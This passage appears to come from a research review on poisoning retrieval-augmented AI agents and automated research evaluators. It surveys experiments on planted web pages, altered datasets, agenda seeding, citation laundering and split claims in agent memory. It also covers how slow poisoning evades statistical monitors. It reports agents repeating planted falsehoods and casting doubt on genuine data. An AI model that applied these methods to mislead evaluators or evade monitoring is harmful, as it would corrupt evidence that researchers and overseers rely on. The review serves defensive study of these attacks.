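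Retrieving more passages can both help and hinder an attack. Passing on five passages instead of two raised the share of searches that returned a planted passage by 9 percentage points, because a passage can make a longer list with a lower score. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, longer lists made attacks less successful because the extra places went to honest texts. Reading more abstracts should therefore help an automated evaluator if the field has plenty of good ones, and may hurt if it doesn't.

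Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the attack's success by 4 points. Planting the false passages in the second copy as well raised it by 6 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. Evaluators that query several indexes at once, as AutoResearchClaw does, may therefore gain little protection, because a preprint planted in arXiv will probably reach the other indexes too.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

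In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested an attack they call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), in which an attacker edits a page that deep research agents already retrieve.

They began by measuring how often the same page comes back. For a group of n related questions, the recurrence of a page is the share of those questions for which the agent retrieves it:

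recurrence = (number of questions that retrieve the page) / n

The team ran 176 questions on eleven topics, such as antivirus software and dating apps, through three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Many differently worded searches returned the same few Reddit threads and videos. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for eleven questions about comparing products.

The team then chose the user-written page that recurred most often for each agent and topic, and added about thirteen words recommending something that does not exist, such as an imaginary restaurant. They inserted the words using software between the search engine and the agent, so nobody else saw them. The attack had no effect unless the page appeared in the search engine's own results.

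The paper's figures fit the two-factor formula well. Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the imaginary item in its report in about half of those, or 30.7% of all runs. The abstract's range of 38 to 51% for the three agents counts only runs that retrieved the page. When the agents read whole Reddit threads and the planted words made up 4% of the text or less, the rate after retrieval was still 30 to 53%.

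The agents recommended an imaginary roadside-assistance service in 67 to 100% of the runs that retrieved it, but an imaginary cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that the models are more sceptical about unknown cryptocurrencies. Systems that evaluate research might likewise accept a modest claim in an abstract more often than a sensational one.

In a literature index, the pages that recur often are probably review articles and well-known early papers. Strangers cannot comment on these as they can on a Reddit thread, so far fewer people could carry out the attack than WARP assumes. Getting a report to mention one more product is also easier than getting an evaluator to reverse a judgement.

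### Attacks on scientific material

In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested a poisoned abstract on a medical knowledge graph, a network of drugs, diseases and other items that software assembles from published papers. Researchers use such graphs to rank drugs that might be relevant to a disease, and a single malicious abstract was enough to shift the rankings. The software that builds a graph adopts an abstract's claim by recording it as a link, without weighing the abstract against others.

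Other researchers have since proposed using knowledge graphs to check the output of language models. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, object that these graphs are built from the literature, so a large enough attack on the literature could corrupt the check as well. They planted datasets instead of papers because they think papers may be getting harder to plant. Preprint servers have tightened their rules, and a fake paper needs distinctive words, such as "bixonimania", to be easy to find.

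The researchers chose five topics that research agents might investigate: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on motivation. For each topic, they took a genuine dataset and made two altered versions, one that contradicted what the original supported and one that exaggerated or reversed a trend in the other direction. They gave every version a misleading description and uploaded these to private storage on four data-sharing platforms, where only the test agents could see them.

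Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) then researched the topics. One author altered the data, and another independently wrote the research prompts, which never mentioned a dataset. Each agent ran three prompts per topic five times, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the final report contained the poisoned results with no caveat or sign of suspicion. That is about 59% of the runs that retrieved the dataset, or about 70% including reports with a caveat or partial suspicion. The direction of the false result made no significant difference, so an attacker could presumably push a conclusion either way.

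The agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6%). They attributed it to careless methods or reporting in 23 of those runs and recognised manipulation in only four. Codex was the hardest to fool, with attacks fully succeeding in 31% of runs, compared with 55% for Claude Code and 62% for Gemini CLI.

Agents reached poisoned conclusions less often when the prompt asked for critical analysis. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the drop to retrieval, because agents with the critical prompt found the altered data less often. But their figures suggest that more of the drop came after retrieval. Between the shortest prompt and the critical one, retrieval fell from 91% to 77% of runs, while poisoned conclusions fell from 61% to 27% of all runs and from 68% to 35% of runs that retrieved the data. The agents still rarely recognised the data as false. More often they set it aside because it did not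 suit the method the prompt called for.

Retrieving the authentic evidence does not guarantee that a system will prefer it. Some agents that had both versions of a dataset cast doubt on the authentic one. The altered dataset's description could include a claim that the original had methodological flaws, and the agents repeated the criticism. One agent stated that the altered data came from a pre-registered study, though nobody had claimed this. Another stated that a peer-reviewed article citing the original dataset also cited the altered copy.

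These are the closest results so far to an attack on automated research, but the agents were analysing data, not scoring papers. They also searched through a tool the team wrote and told them to use first. All five topics are social questions with disputed evidence, and a model may have stronger priors about chemistry. A second language model classified the outcomes, and its labels agreed well with a human's on the 10% of runs that both examined.

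### Which assumptions fail for a real index?

Luo and colleagues argue that success rates from different studies cannot be compared unless each study reports what its attacker knew and could do. The experiments above differ greatly in this respect.

| Experiment | What the attacker knew of the question | Access to the retriever's internals | What the system searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Its exact wording | In one of two versions | 2.7 to 21 million passages |
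| ToxicRAG | Its exact wording | No | Mostly 115 to 9,139 honest passages |
| WARP | Its topic and most of the test questions | No | Google results |
| Gyevnár and colleagues | Its general topic | No | Four data-sharing platforms |

Someone who poisons a literature index will rarely know the exact queries an evaluator will use, because the evaluator writes them from a proposal that may not exist yet when the attacker plants the record. Of the thirteen attacks in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, ten require the attacker to know the targeted query, including all seven that push a chosen answer. But a rough guess at the query may be enough. When Zou and colleagues planted their texts and then had a model reword the questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. The dataset experiment worked without any knowledge of the prompts. Papers within a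 line of research share a vocabulary, so an attacker could target the whole line and wait for proposals.

An attacker's knowledge of the retriever seems to matter less, at least for systems that rank by similarity alone. PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG ranked texts this way, but real indexes may also use citation count, date or venue. WARP and the dataset experiment relied on the search functions of Google and the data platforms, which may weigh other signals, but neither measured the effect of citation counts. A new planted abstract with no citations would rank low in an evaluator that sorts by citation count, such as the second version of the AI Scientist. This might protect the evaluator, or it might lead attackers to buy citations first.

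Testing an attack on a small collection makes it look easier than it is, but the number of documents does not protect a large one. PoisonedRAG worked among millions of passages and failed when the collection held more honest answers to the same question. In the battery index, the dozen or so abstracts that resemble a given proposal matter more than the total of 2,000.

Adopting a false claim also means something different for evaluators than for these test systems. Most of the test questions had one short answer, and the model either gave the false one or did not. An evaluator rating how promising line A is must weigh ten abstracts, and one false claim might lower the line's score slightly or not at all. A novelty checker is easier to mislead, because a planted abstract can affect its verdict even if it discounts the abstract's results.

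The attackers in these experiments planted all their texts at once, and nearly all of the texts stated something false, so an editor who checked them against other sources could reject them. Slow poisoning would need records that pass that check, and these success rates do not show how well such records would work.

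## How can records that are each harmless mislead together?

An editor who checks every new abstract in the battery index can reject a fabricated result, but has no reason to reject a record that is harmless on its own, because it is true, plausible or trivial and misleads only when combined with others. The table lists five ways to build a misleading set from such records, each with an example that favours line A.

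| Mechanism | What someone adds to the battery index | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting true findings | Accurate summaries of twenty studies in which material A beat material B, and of none in which B beat A | The proportion |
| Repeating one claim | One laboratory's result on A's lifetime, restated in a preprint, a thesis and a review | The apparent number of independent tests |
| Changing the criterion | A new measure of battery quality, with data showing that A leads on it | The importance of the measure |
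| Misattaching a source | A review that calls B unsafe and cites a respected paper, which measured only B's cost | The link between claim and source |
| Splitting an inference | One abstract reporting that cells which build up gas fail early, and another that B gives off gas on its first charge, which manufacturers vent | The conclusion that B fails early |

Selecting which facts to include, introducing a new criterion, and splitting an inference across records can each mislead using only true statements. Repeating a claim across records hides the fact that the copies share one origin. A citation attached to the wrong claim is false, but only someone who opens the cited paper will notice. Researchers have tested versions of all five methods on AI systems, though none of the tests used a literature index.

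### True findings that favour one side

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, tested passages that argue one side of an open question without stating falsehoods. They used 452 controversial questions, such as whether governments should tighten carbon rules, and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, a language model was told to stick to the facts and write passages that all leaned the same way. They added one, five or ten of these to the collection, and the retriever forwarded the five passages it ranked highest, whether added or original.

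To measure how far a text leans, Wu and Saxena took several passages with different views on the same question and converted them into vectors. They then found the direction u along which these vectors differed most. Since all the passages share a topic, that direction should mostly reflect their stance. The polarization score of a text d with vector E(d) is its position along that direction:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

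The bias of an answer is its score after the attack minus its score before. On a sample of 350 passages, the scores closely matched a language model's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition.

Answers moved in the direction the attacker wanted, and further as more passages were planted. The shifts were similar in three models, from a small open one to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, even though they were prompted to think critically. The planted passages also displaced 15 to 98% of the relevant honest ones, depending on how many were planted.

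An automated fact-checker did not distinguish planted passages from honest ones. Of the claims it could judge, it rated 73 to 79% as supported in the planted passages and 63% in the Wikipedia text. But it could not judge about 70% of the sentences in either, so nobody has shown that the planted passages were entirely true.

The attack worked less well on questions with narrow answers. Wu and Saxena expect it to have little scope where the facts are settled, because few accurate passages then depart from the mainstream view. Questions between rival lines of research are usually unsettled, so an evaluator that compares how promising those lines are would be more vulnerable.

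*Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker writes new documents based on each biased answer and adds them to the database, so the bias accumulates. The paper's example is gender bias, but the attack resembles slow poisoning more closely than planting a single batch of texts would.

A true finding can also mislead when it answers a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed one detail in each of a set of questions with known answers, so that the answer changed. In one pair, the questions were which film officially won the Oscar for best picture and which film the presenters first announced by mistake. The study added accurate documents about the altered question and then asked the original one.

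Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three search agents and four sets of questions. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%. Between 5 and 36% of answers correctly answered a different question, depending on the agent and the question set. The extra documents sometimes helped. Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one set, apparently because it used the neighbouring fact as a clue.

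For the web-search questions, the team mixed its documents into Google's results instead of publishing them, so the experiment tested how agents use such evidence but not whether they would find it. In the battery index, a true abstract on how long A lasts at 60 °C could likewise mislead an agent answering a question about room temperature. Human readers make this mistake too, but an expert would probably notice the temperature.

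### One claim that looks like many

A finding is better supported when ten laboratories report it than when one laboratory reports it ten times. An automated evaluator that reads ten abstracts may not be able to tell these cases apart.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also gave one agent ten accurate documents per question. The agent answered 49.5% of the original questions correctly when all ten documents concerned the same altered question, and 73.0% when they concerned several different altered questions. Repeating one irrelevant fact therefore did more damage than mixing several, although the test covered only one agent, with about 100 runs for each arrangement.

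Fake corroboration has already misled commercial chatbots. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation made up a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect under controlled conditions in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They combined 72,039 real web pages about consumer products with 770 fake ones promoting invented brands. They wrote the fake pages in three versions that made the same false claims. The plainest version stated the claims, the second put them in a natural-looking guide or review, and the most elaborate added ratings, certificates, test reports and user feedback.

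Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions with each version. With an ordinary prompt, the agents recommended an invented brand in about 43% of the runs where they encountered the plain version and about 51% of the runs where they encountered the elaborate one. A prompt that warned of manipulation lowered these rates to 28.6% and 38.6%, but the elaborate version remained more effective.

The warned agents obtained independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs with every version, so they did not check less when the evidence looked better. What they found changed their minds less often when the false claim came with apparent support, although very few runs reached that stage. Not every agent followed the pattern. With the ordinary prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from 30% to 52%, while Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, stayed at about 36 to 38%.

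Bi and colleagues kept the number of fake pages constant, so their experiment tests the effect of how convincing the support looked, not how often the claim was repeated. In scholarship, replications, reviews and citations provide this kind of support. They are harder to fake than user ratings, but even a genuine review that restates one laboratory's result can look like a second confirmation.

### A new criterion of comparison

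Someone who wants a system to recommend a mediocre product can claim the product is the best or change what "best" means. Luo and colleagues call the second approach agenda seeding, and compared the two in an experiment of 3,520 runs.

They worked in an offline sandbox, where they could fix the right answer in advance. In each of 20 categories of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations, they invented five products and set their scores on four ordinary buying criteria. The best product led on three of the four criteria, and the attacks promoted the third-ranked product. A language model wrote 18 honest pages for each category, including reviews, buying guides, forum threads and news. In a sparse version of the collection, they kept only six honest pages for the category under attack, to imitate a topic that few people write about.

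The agent under test searched in three rounds. It started with three queries, received the four best pages for each, took notes, and based its next queries on what it had read. It then wrote a report of 300 to 500 words that ranked the products and named a top pick.

Each attack was limited to three pages, on three new websites, and the attacker did not know the agent's queries. For direct promotion, all three pages called the target the best overall. A variant added a sentence to each page telling AI assistants to recommend the target.

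For agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that agreed with the honest pages about the leading products and never mentioned the target. It added a passage about an invented measure, such as the "Transient Load Stability Index" for power stations, and claimed that most reviews overlooked it. A laboratory report and a technical explainer then discussed the measure and put the target far ahead on it.

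The table shows how often the agent's top pick was the target or the genuinely best product. Each figure comes from 100 runs across three models. The remaining runs tested defences and variants.

| Attack | Target picked, dense collection | Target picked, sparse collection | Best product picked, dense / sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% / 93% |
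| Direct promotion with an instruction to AI | 5% | 1% | 94% / 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% / 64% |

Direct promotion failed even though the agent read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly every report. The agent sided with the honest pages that contradicted them, which were more numerous. Under agenda seeding, at least 96% of reports mentioned the invented measure, and the agent searched for it by name in 72% of runs on the dense collection and 88% on the sparse one.

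Honest sources can outweigh a false verdict because they contain other verdicts, but they contain nothing about a new criterion that an attacker introduces. The attacker's few pages then supply all the evidence on that criterion, even if they are a tiny fraction of the pages the agent reads.

A calculation for the battery index shows how little a new criterion needs to weigh. Suppose an evaluator scores each line out of 10, and that line A averages 6 on the three established criteria and line B averages 8. On a new criterion, A scores 9 and B scores 2. If the evaluator gives the new criterion a weight w and the old average the rest, A overtakes B when

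6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 2w

This holds when w is more than 2/9, or about 22%. An evaluator that weights all four criteria equally gives the new one 25%, so A wins by 6.75 to 6.5 without anyone having to dispute a result that favoured B.

The three models differed mainly in this last step. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented measure in every report but made the target its top pick in only 2.5% of dense runs and 7.5% of sparse runs. A doubtful criterion can therefore appear in a report without determining the top pick. Qwen3.8-Flash picked the target first in 22.5% of dense runs and 47.5% of sparse runs, and Kimi-K3 did in 30% of both.

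The buying guide seems to have helped the attack, but the attack did not depend on it. When Luo and colleagues removed the guide and retested two of the models, the target's share of top picks fell from 12.5% to 10.0% on the dense collection and from 27.5% to 18.8% on the sparse one. With so few runs, these drops are too small to be conclusive. On the sparse collection, the agent's first general queries usually found pages about the measure anyway.

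Research evaluators are vulnerable to the same manoeuvre whenever they must decide what counts as good research. Scientists often revise their criteria, so an abstract that proposes a new measure looks like ordinary science. A battery researcher, for example, might sincerely argue that charging speed matters more than capacity. An evaluator with a fixed list of precise criteria should be harder to influence. Retrieved text can more easily change how an evaluator interprets a vague criterion such as "significance", which AAAI's review system assessed with the help of a web search. Agenda seeding should have the least effect on a novelty checker, which only looks for earlier work that covers a claim.

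The size of the effect in shopping does not carry over to science. The models had no background knowledge of the invented products or measures, but they know from training what battery researchers usually measure. The collections were tiny, and one language model wrote them. The search engine used BM25, which gives more weight to rare words and so would put the attacker's pages first in any search for an invented name. Luo and colleagues present the result as evidence that the attack can work, not as a success rate for real systems. They also tested a remedy, provenance tagging, which marks pages that the agent found only by following up a concept from a single site.

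A scientific version could be stronger in one respect. The sandbox measures were fictitious, so anyone who tried to trace them would have found nothing. Someone promoting line A could instead report true data on a real measure where A does lead, though nobody has tested this version.

### A claim attached to the wrong source

Readers often judge a claim by the source cited for it. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested whether a planted document could make a model give a false answer and credit it to a trustworthy source. Guo calls this citation laundering. Each question came with three documents. Two were genuine sources with evidence for the right answer, and Guo replaced the third with a text that stated a false answer and claimed that one of the genuine sources confirmed it.

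On the main test model, the share of answers containing the falsehood rose from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers both contained it and cited the chosen genuine document. Making the model repeat a false claim was much easier than controlling which source it cited.

Guo then asked which document had actually produced each answer. The test removes one document at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the model's possible answers change:

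Δᵢ = KL( p(answer | all documents) ‖ p(answer | all except document i) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when removing the document changes nothing. The causal citation gap is the largest value minus the cited document's value, so it is zero when the model cited the document that influenced it most.

By this test, the planted document had the most influence in only five of the 13 laundered answers. In seven others, the cited document had the most influence, which Guo does not count as laundering. This lowers the laundering rate on the main model from 13% to 5%.

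Before this correction, the rate among the six small models in the study ranged from close to zero, for a model that seldom cited anything, to 64%. The planted text contained no instructions. Guo concludes that the models most willing to cite sources are also the easiest to mislead about them.

The planted text identified the genuine document by its number in the prompt, and Guo could put that document in the position the model preferred to cite. Somebody who posts an abstract controls neither the number nor the position. But an abstract can name a genuine paper by author and year, which stay the same in every prompt, and a hurried human referee might also accept such a citation. No one has tested whether an automated evaluator would repeat it. Models also make this mistake without being steered toward it, as one agent did in the experiment with altered datasets.

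### A false inference in pieces

In the table's gas example, neither abstract states that material B fails early. An evaluator can draw that wrong conclusion only if it retrieves both.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied split claims in the memory of AI agents, which store notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. In one example, an attacker makes one claim in each of three conversations: that a company has two environments for running its software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one is at a certain web address, which the attacker owns. An agent that later combines the notes will send the company's software to that address.

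In tests of ten models without defences, split claims corrupted the agent's later behaviour in 52% of cases, compared with 45% for single false notes. A consistency check on each note before storage cut the rate for single notes to 4.8%, but the rate for split claims only to 22.5%. This is the most direct evidence that checking one record at a time can miss harm that arises from several. However, one fragment gave the attacker's address, which a suspicious reader could have looked up, so the fragments were not all innocent.

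To confirm that the harm came from the combination, Gao and colleagues removed notes from memory and measured how much the answer changed. If Δᵢ is the change after removing note i, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing notes i and j together, the interaction between them is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

If the false answer depends on both notes, removing either one undoes it. The effects of removing each note separately then add up to more than the effect of removing both, so Ω is positive. If the notes act independently, Ω is about zero. For split claims, Ω averaged 0.18, compared with a 0.48 change in the score from removing all the fragments.

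A split claim fails when its parts are not retrieved together. With checks on new notes in place, 39% of the split claims got into memory, but the agent never retrieved all their parts at once. The same difficulty would apply in the battery index. If three abstracts each had an independent 70% chance of reaching the top ten, all three would appear in only 34% of searches. The true figure could be higher, because abstracts on the same subject tend to appear together.

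Two related studies used only true posts. *Lying with Truths* (2026) simulates a social network in which cooperating AI agents try to convince others of a rumour. The agents can use only posts that a dataset labels as true or as non-rumours, but the conclusions they promote come from rumours labelled false or unverified. A later study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), distinguishes between whether each post is true, what the posts jointly establish, and whether the model accepts the conclusion. A model is misled when it accepts a conclusion that the true posts do not establish. The agents in these simulations can arrange their posts in a persuasive order, whereas in a literature index the retriever sets the order.

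### When every record is true, is it still poisoning?

Suppose a firm with patents on material A pays for honest studies, publishes only the favourable ones, and posts accurate summaries of them for years. The index fills with true records, and evaluators start to prefer research on A. It is not obvious that this counts as an attack.

Wu and Saxena would call this an attack if the firm acted secretly. They define the threat as an outsider's "covert, unauthorized redistribution" of the views a system retrieves. Under their definition, one compares the results before and after, so nobody has to decide which view is right or neutral. The firm also can't excuse itself by showing that each statement was true, which is reasonable because people who rely on the evaluator still get a false picture of the field.

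The definition fits an open index less well than a private database. A preprint server invites submissions, so it is unclear what would make a true paper unauthorised, and every new paper changes what a search returns. The original balance of views may not deserve protection either. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and a scientist who quietly posted the missing negative ones would also be changing that balance.

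The opposing view is that this is advocacy, and that science depends on it. Researchers choose which results to write up, propose measures on which their methods do well, and cite the papers that support them. Their rivals do the same, and readers weigh the arguments. On this view, an evaluator that cannot weigh them is at fault. Zhang, Huang and colleagues likewise describe their own test documents as "not at fault" for the agents' errors. There is also a practical reason to avoid the word "poisoning". An index that deleted true records because they favoured one side would itself be slanting the literature.

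But advocacy depends on readers knowing who is arguing and rivals having a chance to reply, and a slow campaign would remove both conditions. Twenty papers under unconnected names do not look like one firm's case, and rivals do not reply to a campaign they have not noticed. Selective sharing can mislead even when readers know who is sharing, as researchers have explored with formal models of scientific communities, but those readers at least have a reason to ask what is missing.

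Concealment therefore separates an attack from an argument better than falsehood does. The firm is making an argument if the records would still persuade a competent reader after each one disclosed who had paid for it and how many unfavourable results the payer had left out. If the campaign works only because readers do not know these things, it is fair to call it an attack, even though every sentence is true. The test has to assume a competent reader, because an AI evaluator might ignore the disclosure and count the twenty abstracts anyway.

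## Why would slow corruption be hard to detect?

The patent holder's campaign for material A works only while nobody notices it. To detect it, someone would have to spot a few extra records a month, when the number of new records naturally varies by more than that, and then show that the extra records were part of a plan.

### Small changes take years to show

The battery index takes in about 40 abstracts a month. If papers arrive independently of one another, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 6.3 here. Months with 34 or 46 abstracts are therefore ordinary, and a monitor couldn't distinguish five extra abstracts in one month from normal variation.

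Several months together tell more. Over n months, a campaign that adds δ records a month adds nδ in total, while the random variation in the total grows only as the square root of n. Suppose the monitor knows that the honest rate is μ = 40 and raises an alarm if the total after n months is too high. The number of months needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² μ / δ²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real campaign. This makes (z₁ + z₂)² about 6.18, so n is about 247/δ².

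| Extra records a month | Months until the test has 80% power | Records planted by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 62 | 124 |
| 1 | 247 (over 20 years) | 247 |

Halving the rate of corruption quadruples the wait before the test is likely to detect it, so a slower campaign gets more records into the index first. The campaign of a hundred abstracts over four years, at about two a month, would end before the 62 months were up, though a test at the end would still have roughly a 70% chance of detecting it.

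The monitor must estimate the honest rate from past months, and that estimate has some error. With two years of clean history, a campaign of five a month takes about 17 months to detect, instead of the 10 it would take if the monitor knew the honest rate exactly. For a campaign of two a month, the error is so large that the monitor never reaches 80% power, however long it waits. It would need more than five years of clean history to do so.

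Real fields also grow. If battery research expands by 5% a year, then after the first year honest authors will be adding two extra abstracts a month, as many as the campaign adds. And papers cluster around conference deadlines, so monthly counts vary more than the Poisson formula assumes. If the variance is twice as large, detection takes twice as long.

A monitor who does not know when a campaign might start would probably use a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of the excess:

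S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − δ/2)

To look for five extra records a month, the monitor keeps a running total. Each month it adds the number of new abstracts minus 42.5, never letting the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. After months of 47, 41 and 49 abstracts, the total is 4.5, then 3, then 9.5. A threshold of about 28 produces one false alarm every 20 years on average. Five planted records a month raise the total by 2.5 a month, so the alarm comes after about 11 months. If the monitor is tuned to detect one extra record a month with the same rate of false alarms, detection takes about six years, and by then the test would also have raised a false alarm on roughly one in four honest indexes.

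Counting a narrower set of papers shortens the wait considerably. If the monitor counts only abstracts on line A, which arrive at 20 a month, every wait in the table halves. For a single claim that attracts two papers a month, one extra paper a month becomes detectable after about a year. But it is hard to know which claim to watch. Watching a hundred claims at a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms, and tightening the test to prevent them lengthens the wait to nearly three years.

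Some attacks would be too small for any such count to detect. In the earlier calculation, five well-aimed abstracts were enough to raise line A's share of the top ten from five to seven or eight, and the number of abstracts arriving each month ordinarily varies by more than that.

### A moving baseline absorbs the drift

Because fields grow, a sensible monitor would keep updating its baseline, but the baseline would then come to include planted records. Suppose the monitor compares each month with the average of the previous twelve, and someone starts adding five records a month. The planted records raise the count above the average by five in the first month, by 2.5 in the seventh, and by zero from the thirteenth on, because by then every month in the average also contains five planted records.

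The same problem arises in network security. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that monitored traffic on an American research network. The detector learned the usual pattern of variation from one week's traffic and flagged departures from it the following week. An attacker who planned to flood a victim with traffic could first send junk along the same route, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

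After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After a week of junk that raised traffic on the route by 10%, it missed 24%. In the gradual version, which the team called Boiling Frog, the attacker raised the volume by 5% each week, and after three weeks the attack had a 50% chance of getting through. In a longer paper, *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) found that the gradual method could match the quick ones with far less junk, but took longer. They also built a detector that used statistics less sensitive to extreme values, and it resisted poisoning much better.

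In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues applied the same fable to network coordinate systems, in which computers place one another on a virtual map to estimate the delay between any two of them without measuring it. To keep out false reports, some of these systems reject a position that differs too much from the reports they accepted before. The attackers reported false positions, each too slightly wrong to be rejected.

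When attackers made up 5% of the network, the typical delay estimate was off by 28% after two hours and by 57% after 14 hours, compared with less than 15% in normal operation. By the end, each attacker had been contacted only about ten times. The method also defeated a system with a core of trusted members and another in which members vouched for one another. Chan-Tin and colleagues argue that it should work against any such system, because delays on a real network change and the system has to accept new values. The research literature also changes, so an index has to accept new papers.

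The analogy is limited because these attackers sent false data to machines that updated within hours or weeks, and they could target their attacks precisely because they knew how the detector worked. Some later findings were also less alarming. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural-network detectors for industrial equipment, which keep learning as they run, were harder to poison than expected.

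Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, show mathematically why memory matters. Their detector represents past items as points, computes the average position of n of them, and rejects any new item that lies farther from this centre than a fixed radius. The best strategy for an attacker is to keep submitting items right at the boundary, each of which drags the centre a little further. If the detector remembers everything, then after i planted items the centre has moved by at most

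D = ln(1 + i/n)

where D is measured in radii. Moving it by D therefore takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) items, which grows exponentially. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of items, D is simply i/n.

If n = 480, one year's intake of the battery index, moving the centre by three radii would take at least 9,161 planted records against the detector that keeps every record, and 1,440 against the one with a fixed memory. Keeping every record is much safer, but it also makes the detector slow to follow honest changes in the field, and following those changes is the reason for updating it.

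Those figures assume that only the attacker adds items. If the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the new items, Kloft and Laskov calculate that the centre's expected movement is at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts, because the honest items keep pulling it back. For two planted abstracts to every 40 honest ones, the limit is 5% of the radius.

A campaign small enough to hide in the monthly count is also too small to shift the average of the index by much. This is a serious argument against worrying about slow poisoning, and it should hold for a general monitor of the kind Kloft and Laskov describe, but it is weaker here for two reasons. Their honest items come from a fixed source that the attack does not affect, whereas scientists read new abstracts, cite them and sometimes change what they work on. An evaluator also uses only the ten abstracts nearest to its query,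 and these can change even if the average of the index does not.

Detectors that monitor a retrieval system over time are slow to test. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) describes one that looks for a sudden rise in how often a system retrieves a previously dormant document. The paper does not evaluate the detector, because that would require a system in long-term use. A slow campaign also might not produce the sudden rise that the detector looks for.

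### Careless errors look the same

Suppose the monitor does find something odd. The likeliest explanation is that somebody was careless with a chatbot.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Software checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 to works that do not exist, in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, and the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277. Three reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the software in 91% of cases, but nobody measured how many fabrications it missed.

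Practical Neurology noted that the audit could not establish why the fabricated references were there. Possible causes include paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI. Topaz told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that many were probably honest mistakes. However, in one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

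Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works. If publishers leave demonstrably false references alone, they are unlikely to investigate a true abstract that only shifts the balance of evidence.

A larger audit suggests that the problem is much bigger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. They searched several databases for each title and counted those they could not find. Some titles had always been missing because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the rate before language models came into wide use as a baseline and attributed the excess to invention by AI. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming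 that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Even on the same archive, the two audits' estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, though a reference to a non-existent title is about the simplest error there is. Zhao and colleagues estimated that invented references made up 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central in August 2025. The rate that Topaz and colleagues found for the last quarter of that year works out at about 0.013%. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper will usually lack.

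At the lower rate, the battery index would add about two papers with invented references a year. At the higher rate, estimated from the growth on arXiv in papers with a small share of untraceable references, it would add about 17. At either rate, a few such papers in the index would not be a sign of a campaign.

The contamination is also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references were untraceable rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth were untraceable rose by 3.6 points. Moderators and editors catch few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version.

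Accidental errors can also favour some researchers over others. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. Anyone who searched the data for unearned credit would find a pattern favouring famous researchers, even though no one had intended it. A deliberate campaign to promote a well-established line of research could look much the same.

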